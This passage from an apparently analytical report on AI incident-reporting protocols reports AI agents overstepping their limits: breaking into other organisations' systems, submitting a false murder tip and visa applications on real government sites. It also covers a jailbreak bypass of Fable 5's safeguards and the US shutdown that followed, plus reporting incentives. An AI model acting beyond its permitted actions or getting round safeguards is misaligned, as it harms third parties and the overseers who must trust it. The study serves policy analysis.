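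A third announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came on 9 October. It describes less serious behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case, a model that was meant to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved.

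One of those agencies was the Philadelphia Police Department. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates. On 18 July, while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip on the department's website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, two days before it told the public.

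| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July, after the outage of the 4th | July | Hugging Face had already detected the attack | By 22 July |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Two by 30 July, the third later | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
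| A false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| False visa applications | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72. California's deadline didn't apply, and it wouldn't have required an earlier report if it had, because it runs from the day of discovery. Anthropic reported the tip nine days after discovering it, which would have met California's deadline but missed a 72-hour one.

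As in many disease outbreaks, most of the delay in the January break-in came before anyone noticed it. A shorter reporting deadline would not reduce that delay. The federal guidance calls on developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did, which addresses the problem more directly, but logs only help if someone reads them.

Anthropic's behaviour is still better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's prompt disclosure in July. Two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the break-ins, and the police had dismissed the tip as spam, so the company could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. But Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about how each incident unfolded. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic to commit to a report on the first three break-ins that is as detailed as OpenAI's and includes a complete timeline.

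### Employees who talk to outsiders

When a company doesn't report something, its employees may be the only other people who can. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A month earlier, Korbak had said publicly that he was worried about how hard it was to monitor Astra's reasoning.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how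 he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

A company can reasonably control how its staff share confidential material, even with an evaluator it has invited in, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did more than that. But rules about how staff communicate also affect what an evaluator learns. If staff think an informal answer could get them fired, they will tend to give METR only what their managers have approved. OpenAI has since agreed to let assessors from METR and three other organisations work inside the company, so the question of how freely staff can talk to evaluators will come up again.

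SB 53 protects some of the people in this position. A frontier developer may not gag an employee whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, or punish them for reporting, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

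The protection depends on whom the employee tells. The law lists the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not outside evaluators or journalists. A researcher who took a concern to METR would have a much weaker claim under SB 53 than one who took it to the attorney general, even though METR is better equipped to judge it. The three researchers might have a claim if they also raised their concerns inside OpenAI, but it isn't publicly clear what they said or to whom.

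New York offers whistleblowers less protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists a ban on firing employees who flag risks among the original bill's main requirements, but the final law appears to have dropped it. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

California's rule for employees is broader than its rule for their employers, and the difference matters for unreleased models. A company that finds a dangerous capability in such a model has no incident to report and may not owe its next summary for months. But a member of its safety team who reasonably believes the company is handling the model dangerously can tell the attorney general the same day.

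## What did governments do when they learned of a dangerous model?

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. The government had learned of the danger when the chief executive of another company mentioned it during a phone call about something else, rather than through a reporting rule.

### What Washington had in place

At the start of his second term, President Trump rescinded a 2023 order under which the Commerce Department was to collect safety-test results from developers of powerful models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Voluntary testing continued at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and every major American developer was taking part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs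 Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards so it could look for dangerous abilities.

Because of Claude Mythos Preview, some officials came to believe that voluntary testing was not enough. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug companies must do with new drugs. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials were also discussing having the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use. Figures close to Silicon Valley pushed back, and even some supporters of regulation thought that licensing could make it harder for American companies to compete with China.

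Trump postponed one draft of an executive order and signed another on 2 June (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The signed order asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, officials had 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models the arrangement covered. The order stated that none of this was a licensing requirement. So in early June the United States had a plan for a response protocol, but the test that would trigger it was not due until August.

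### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms had spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. Anthropic expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

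Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round the safeguards within days and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on a scheduled call with White House officials on 11 June. They suggested that he tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about every company's models, not just Anthropic's.

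The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

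iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He did not explain what created that risk. Officials gave more detail in Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026). One said that Anthropic had known a bypass was possible and released the model anyway, and others said it had failed to "honor" the order of 2 June. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the launch.

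The two sides also disagree about the last few hours. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum was the first sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic could have refused within 90 minutes but could hardly have trained and tested a new safeguard in that time.

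Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. In February, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also given access to Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, though Anthropic's side says it ended that access soon after officials asked. The bypass may therefore have prompted the order without being its only cause.

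Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said the bypass was narrow, that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could already do the same things. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, nobody could release a new model. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing.

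Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, because Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

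### The terms of the settlement

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company did and promised. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also made four commitments to the government:

- Officials will get early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
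- Anthropic will quickly investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and tell the government about them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The second commitment comes closest to the notification rule missing from the state laws, because it covers a serious bypass even if nobody has been harmed. But it sets no deadline beyond "quickly," and Anthropic decides what is significant. None of the four commitments specifies when the government may again order a model withdrawn.

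Anthropic wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone else could find it. Anthropic said the Amazon finding would have scored very low on the first criterion. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, were able to find the same software flaws.

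### An old power put to a new use

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never used one to restrict every foreign national in the world.

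The letter relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two problems. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests Commerce might not already have had that power.

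Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best reply, which is that giving someone access to a model might amount to giving them part of the technology. A rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Distillation seems similar.

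A software company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which left the legal question open. The law firm Spencer Fane called the result a ceasefire in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), which seems right because the government withdrew this order without giving up the power it had claimed.

### What existed and what was improvised

| Part of a protocol | In place by 12 June | Improvised |
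|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None. The NSA's test of hacking ability was due in August | A report that one company's safeguards had a hole |
| Check | CAISI had staff and testing agreements | Officials and Anthropic reviewed the evidence together after the models were offline |
| Notification | Amazon told Anthropic, as is customary with security flaws. No rule covered telling the state | A remark on a call, then a second call to the treasury secretary |
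| Holding action | A legal power designed for other exports | A worldwide ban on foreign users, which became a ban on everyone |
| Condition for lifting | None. The licence requirement applied "until further notice" | A new classifier and four commitments, agreed in negotiation |

The trigger is the weakest part. Even if the NSA's test had been ready, it would not have settled the dispute, which was about whether Fable 5's safeguards still worked. The test would have measured only what a model can do, and nobody disputed that Mythos 5 was extremely good at hacking.

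It is also unclear how much the government checked before sending the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's experts did not share the concern, at least by the end of June.

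Kessler also said that no other department had reviewed the decision, and that this kind of letter didn't require such a review. On 18 June, members of Congress had written to Commerce asking for the factual basis for the decision and its technical evaluation. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process attached to one of the powers it cited (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

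### Was it right to act so fast?

The case for the government starts with its speed, since it removed a possible danger little more than a day after hearing about it. By comparison, Guinea's Ebola outbreak spread for almost three months before anyone reported it, and PHP's volunteers left a serious flaw unfixed for two years. The danger was also plausible, because Anthropic had been saying since April that models of this class were too dangerous for general sale without safeguards, and someone had found a weakness in the safeguards. Officials could not know in a single afternoon how serious the weakness was. If it had been serious, every day spent gathering evidence would have given attackers another day with the model, whereas a mistaken shutdown could be reversed.

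Mayer Brown doubted much of the legal reasoning but accepted that the public record gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Sacks, who usually dismisses such fears, had conceded that the hacking risks from Mythos were "more on the real side".

The case against the order is that nobody could tell what evidence would have been enough. Officials gave Anthropic no written finding to answer. The report concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, so defenders who had been using that model to repair their own systems lost access to it. Other companies' models stayed on sale, including those that Anthropic said could do the same things. Because the letter was secret until Bloomberg published it, other developers could not learn what they had to avoid.

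The need for speed justifies the first night much better than it justifies the 18 days. An emergency hold on thin evidence is reasonable if someone then checks the evidence quickly and ends the hold if the evidence proves unsound. In this case, the models stayed off while the two sides negotiated, and the conditions for their return included promises about future models that had little to do with the bypass. Most of the evidence that the bypass was minor comes from Anthropic, which had an enormous financial interest in saying so, but the government has published nothing to contradict it.

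Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if officials react mainly to whatever they happen to hear about, a developer that finds a dangerous biological capability in its own model might hesitate to tell them. Governments that report outbreaks face a similar problem when other countries respond with travel bans. The June case doesn't directly test this fear, because Anthropic did not report itself, but other companies saw what followed when somebody told the White House.

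### A framework that nobody may read

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time it had made such a request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, called the limit a short-term step, and released the model more widely on 9 July. The request was voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best products overnight. Kessler later made the connection when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the June order.

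The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it. The Next Web pointed out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. Companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August could read the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

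The best public description of the framework is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither term clearly. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Various officials take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge.

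This is an improvement on June when measured against the five parts, because the notification comes before release and the restrictions on staff are a real holding action. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the framework leaves the same gap for internal models as company promises that apply only at release. Leaving out open models makes it easier for their developers to release them, but no government can recall the weights once someone has downloaded them.

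The government may have good reason to classify the tests, since developers could use a published hacking benchmark to train models to look harmless on it. That doesn't explain why it should hide who decides, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. In September a coalition from the left and right asked the government to publish the framework, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that month that the framework was still unpublished. As with the government's early rules for keeping software flaws secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials follow it. They also can't tell whether it applied when OpenAI told the administration about Astra in August.

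### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission has acted under a published law, and much more slowly. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

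The first of those break-ins became public in July, so the Commission will have taken about five months to reach the formal stage. The Commission has not stopped anyone from using a model, but companies can at least read the rules it will apply. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these incidents. If it does, Europe has the better procedure but can't apply it to the models it is most worried about.

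### What states owe one another

The June order also cut off foreign governments and companies. Some allies that had been using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems lost access without warning. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". The United States had no duty to consult its allies or to tell them what it thought it had found.

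No treaty obliges a state to tell another about a dangerous AI capability. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest. Its parties agree to exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but only "as appropriate", and they may exclude anything that protects their national security. A government that finds a model able to break into power networks could easily conclude that this exception applies.

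The government institutes that test models also have an international network, which the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and others launched in November 2024. Its members compare testing methods and have run joint exercises, but they have not promised to share alarming results, and China is not a member. If Britain's institute finds a dangerous capability in an American model, it may well tell the US government, but it would do so out of habit and self-interest. By contrast, the International Health Regulations require states to report a dangerous outbreak within 24 hours.

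China has written more detailed domestic emergency rules. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI among the risks that officials should watch. In the same year, its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents by type and severity and sets out how providers should prepare for, detect, handle and review them. The guide is advisory, but separate cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025 are binding. They give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident to the authorities, or one hour if it affects critical infrastructure.

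These deadlines are far shorter than California's 15 days, but both start with an incident, not the discovery of a capability. All the reports go to Chinese authorities, and the rules don't require those authorities to share them with anyone abroad.

The United States and China have been trying to talk about AI since 2024, when a meeting in Geneva went badly. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not require either to warn the other. They agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China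 AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

They went further in September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, when both governments announced that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Their nearly matching statements are quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). (The American statement uses "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.) Economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, but the two governments agreed only to create a channel. Their statements do not set a deadline for warnings, define an incident, or require either side to use the channel.

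The US and China may be able to make only a modest start. Before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the talks should be an exchange of technical practices rather than an arms control-style negotiation, and should leave export controls aside. An incident channel suits that approach, because both governments would want to know quickly whether an attack on a bank or power station came from a runaway agent or the other's military.

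Neither government has the same reason to report a capability as it has to report an incident. Lutnick justified the June order by citing the danger that Chinese military intelligence might get hold of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Telling the Chinese government what the models could do would have shown it what was worth stealing. Even the narrower channel for incidents was apparently not ready by 10 November. Bessent was still describing it as a plan that day, more than six weeks after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

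## Why do some protocols fail while others hold?

Someone can write a protocol in good faith and still want to break it when the time comes to follow it. Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that was best when you made it is no longer best when you have to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion*.

### Sensible to make, costly to keep

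One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. It could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees there, and if people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But people know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. A law against building there would have prevented this.

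Kydland and Prescott assume that the government in this example wants what the public wants and understands the effects of its decisions. It still goes wrong because it decides afresh each time. A promise about next year's policy changes what people do this year, but by next year they have already acted, so whoever decides then has no reason to take that effect into account. Patents raise the same problem, since once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Governments protect patents anyway because they set patent length by a general rule, with future inventors in mind.

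A response protocol also brings many of its benefits early. When the invented company with the power-network model publishes its promise in January, legislators may become less eager to regulate it and cautious researchers more willing to work there. By September the company has already had those benefits and only has to decide whether to miss the launch. It may well want to launch, even if everyone involved was sincere in January. The company is also more tempted than the government in the example, because its interests differ from the public's.

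In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) looked at how people can bind themselves. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is worth $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he simply refuses to pay more, the seller may assume he is bluffing. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying a higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller could get around this by paying the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. An AI company that can rewrite its own framework can release itself from its commitments without needing anyone else's agreement.

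Schelling also noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money, because lenders could not rely on its promise to repay.

Several of the things Schelling thought weaken a commitment appear in the earlier cases. One is a limit with no objective definition, because both sides may later prefer to agree that nobody has crossed it. Another is secrecy, since people can stake their reputation on a promise only if outsiders can see whether they kept it. He also expected anyone who wanted to escape a commitment to look for a new interpretation of it. OpenAI's reading of its own rule for GPT-5.3-Codex may have been an example, or it may have been correct.

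*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage in AI. It distinguishes costly signals, which change the incentives for different choices, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make it difficult or impossible to break the promise. Companies' safety frameworks are at most costly signals, because a company can still train or release a dangerous model.

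### When does it pay to report?

A simple model shows what somebody who finds a dangerous capability has to weigh. A purely self-interested finder reports it if

s·r·H + q·P > C

where

- H is the expected harm if the finder stays silent
- r is the share of that harm that a report would avert
- s is the share of the harm that falls on the finder
- q is the chance that somebody discovers the silence
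- P is the penalty for silence
- C is what reporting costs the finder, for example in delayed sales

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose H = $10 billion, r = 0.3, s = 0.02, q = 0.5 and C = $500 million. Reporting would avert $3 billion of harm, six times what it costs the finder. But the finder bears only 2% of that harm, so it would save $60 million itself.

With a penalty of $1 million, the most that California can seek for one violation of SB 53, the expected penalty is $500,000. Reporting is then worth $60.5 million to the finder and costs $500 million, so silence is much cheaper. With a penalty of $1.5 billion, reporting is worth $810 million and becomes the better choice. The break-even penalty is $880 million, because half of that plus $60 million equals the cost of reporting. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, so only a company with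 a turnover above about $29 billion could be fined that much. The Act also does not require companies to report a capability.

The other terms matter as much as the penalty. If the chance of discovery falls from one in two to one in ten, the break-even penalty rises to $4.4 billion. The finder has enough incentive to report without a penalty if reporting costs less than $60 million, or if the finder bears more than a sixth of the harm, though the second condition is unlikely for most AI risks. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of AI's potential harms would fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little incentive to prevent them.

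The model leaves out a lot, including conscience and reputation. Many people report dangers because they think they should, and a company caught hiding a danger may lose customers and staff as well as pay a fine. The model also treats the decision to report as a single event. Chong He's *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (2023) finds, in a theoretical model of outbreaks, that a country is more willing to report truthfully if it faces the same choice repeatedly.

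The model also assumes the finder already has the finding, but a heavy penalty for hiding test results could lead a company to run fewer tests. Reporting can also expose the finder to lawsuits over whatever went wrong, which adds to C and makes silence more attractive.

### Evidence from meningitis

The best evidence that such incentives change behaviour comes from Africa. After a meningitis outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. The authorities reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries known to have the disease, so a government that reported cases could cause trouble for its pilgrims. But in 1996, an international group began rewarding governments for reporting, by supplying subsidised vaccine to countries whose figures showed an epidemic.

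Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, compared reports from 54 African countries before and after the Saudi rule, and before and after the vaccine became available. Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by an extra five percentage points a year. Once the vaccine was available, the share rose by about six points a year. Reports of measles, which neither change affected, showed no similar pattern.

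The fall was much steeper outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks. A country in the belt would have looked suspicious if it suddenly reported no cases, while one outside could plausibly claim to have none. In the model's terms, q was lower outside the belt.

The study can't prove that governments were hiding cases. When the researchers use measles as a control, the fall looks smaller and is only weakly significant. WHO also introduced a standard method of reporting meningitis along with the vaccine, which probably explains part of the later rise. Vaccinating pilgrims might have prevented some outbreaks, but then reports should also have fallen inside the belt.

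*Concealing Disease*, a study of how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, also found evidence that delays are partly due to states' unwillingness to report, whereas the national focal points who were interviewed mostly described bureaucratic delays.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the earlier verdicts to 17 cases. The "default" is what happens if nobody takes a decision.

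| Case | Cost of complying | Trigger | Who decides | Default | Penalty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian signal, 2015 | Possible embarrassment | Vague: the finders "believe" they have a signal | The finders | Silence | None | Unclear, because the trigger is |
| BLC1 signal, 2020 | Months of checking under public attention | Equally vague | The finders | Silence | None | Kept |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4, 2025 | Very little | Exact: 1% odds | Three separate centres | A warning | None | Kept, at little cost |
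| Mexico, influenza, 2009 | Flights and pork exports | Four questions of judgement | The government | Silence, unless WHO asks | None | Kept |
| Wuhan, 2019–20 | Trade, travel and officials' standing | The same questions, clearly met | Local and national officials | Silence, unless WHO asks | None | Notice kept in part, later sharing broken |
| South Africa, Omicron, 2021 | Flights | The same questions | The government | Silence, unless WHO asks | None | Kept |
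| Uganda, Ebola, 2026 | Travel | The same questions | The government | Silence, unless WHO asks | None | Kept |
| Project Zero and Microsoft, 2015 | A public fight | Exact: 90 days | Google | Automatic publication | None | Kept |
| Anthropic's overdue software flaws, 2026 | Risk to users without a fix | Exact: 90 days | Anthropic | The flaws stay secret | None | Broken |
| Chainguard and PHP, 2026 | Customers wait a few hours | Exact: a set time | PHP's team | Secrecy until that time | Possible exclusion from later embargoes | Broken |
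| EternalBlue, until 2017 | Loss of a spying tool | A weighing of interests | Government agencies | The flaw stays secret | None known | Impossible to check |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Modest | Anthropic can't rule out the capability | Anthropic | Stricter safeguards | None | Kept on misuse, rewritten first on security |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Extra safeguards | Disputed | OpenAI | Release | $1 million per violation | Disputed |
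| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | Ground lost to rivals | Safeguards fall behind | Anthropic | A pause | None for changing the text | Rewritten first |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General sales | None for hacking | Anthropic | Release | None | Never tested |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Delay and costly monitoring | Partly defined | OpenAI | Work continues | $1 million per violation | Kept in part |
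| US order on Fable 5, 2026 | Little, for the government | None | Commerce Department | The models stay on sale | None | No protocol to keep |

The penalties in the table hardly vary, so they explain almost nothing about why some protocols failed and others held. No author in the table faced a penalty anywhere near the break-even figure in the example, yet several kept promises that required sacrifices. Other motives must therefore account for much of their compliance.

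### Vague triggers and interested judges

A precise trigger is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to hold, although vague triggers clearly do some harm. The Russian astronomers had to warn other observatories only if they "believed" they had found something, and they kept the signal to themselves for fifteen months. But Anthropic missed its own 90-day deadline for publishing software flaws, and Chainguard broke an embargo that ended at a stated hour. South Africa reported within days under a rule that depends on vague words like "serious" and "unusual".

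Companies may also keep triggers vague on purpose. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that they resist fixed triggers because ambiguity helps them bargain with regulators and competitors, and leaves managers free to respond to competition. If so, a company that expects to want a way out will write a vague protocol, and better drafting would not remove its desire for one.

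No wording can remove uncertainty about the danger itself. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common effort to prevent a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Anthropic's 2025 rule dealt with this better than most because doubt about Claude Opus 4 counted as a reason to act.

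It is harder to test whether protocols fail because an interested party acts as judge, since one did in most of these cases. The GPT-5.3-Codex case fits this explanation well, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. Anthropic's May 2025 revision also fits well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no outside body could object to that change, demand a justification or impose consequences.

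South Africa and Uganda don't fit this pattern, because they judged their own outbreaks and still reported them. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra doesn't fit well either, although by then the rating was no longer going to stop the launch.

It probably matters more whether the judge benefits from following the protocol. Project Zero gets credit for publishing flaws, so when a deadline expires, it benefits from keeping its promise. This is only a tendency, though, because Anthropic could also have expected credit for publishing its overdue flaws.

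### Punishment and competition

China had reason to expect that reporting the Wuhan outbreak would lead to economic losses. In 2003, it had feared that disclosing SARS would damage its economy and trade, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, and other countries did impose restrictions. South Africa had lost flights over an earlier variant less than a year before it detected Omicron, but it still reported the new variant.

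One possible reason for the difference is that South Africa could not have hidden Omicron for long, because laboratories in Botswana had also found it. Uganda's outbreak was next door to a much larger one that WHO was already following. Both countries were in roughly the same position as countries in the meningitis belt. Their reports are no less creditable for this, but they are weak evidence of what a government does when no one else knows.

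Reporting can also lead to punishment even when nobody acts in bad faith. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) attributes border restrictions during COVID-19 to the side effects of sharing information, rather than to empty promises or evasion by states.

AI companies prefer competition as the explanation. According to Firstpost, Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But six weeks later, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale with OpenAI close behind. Competition also can't explain the delay in Russia or the secrecy in Wuhan.

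In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow AI development without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate that is slower than full-speed development. A company earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do. If the better model gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

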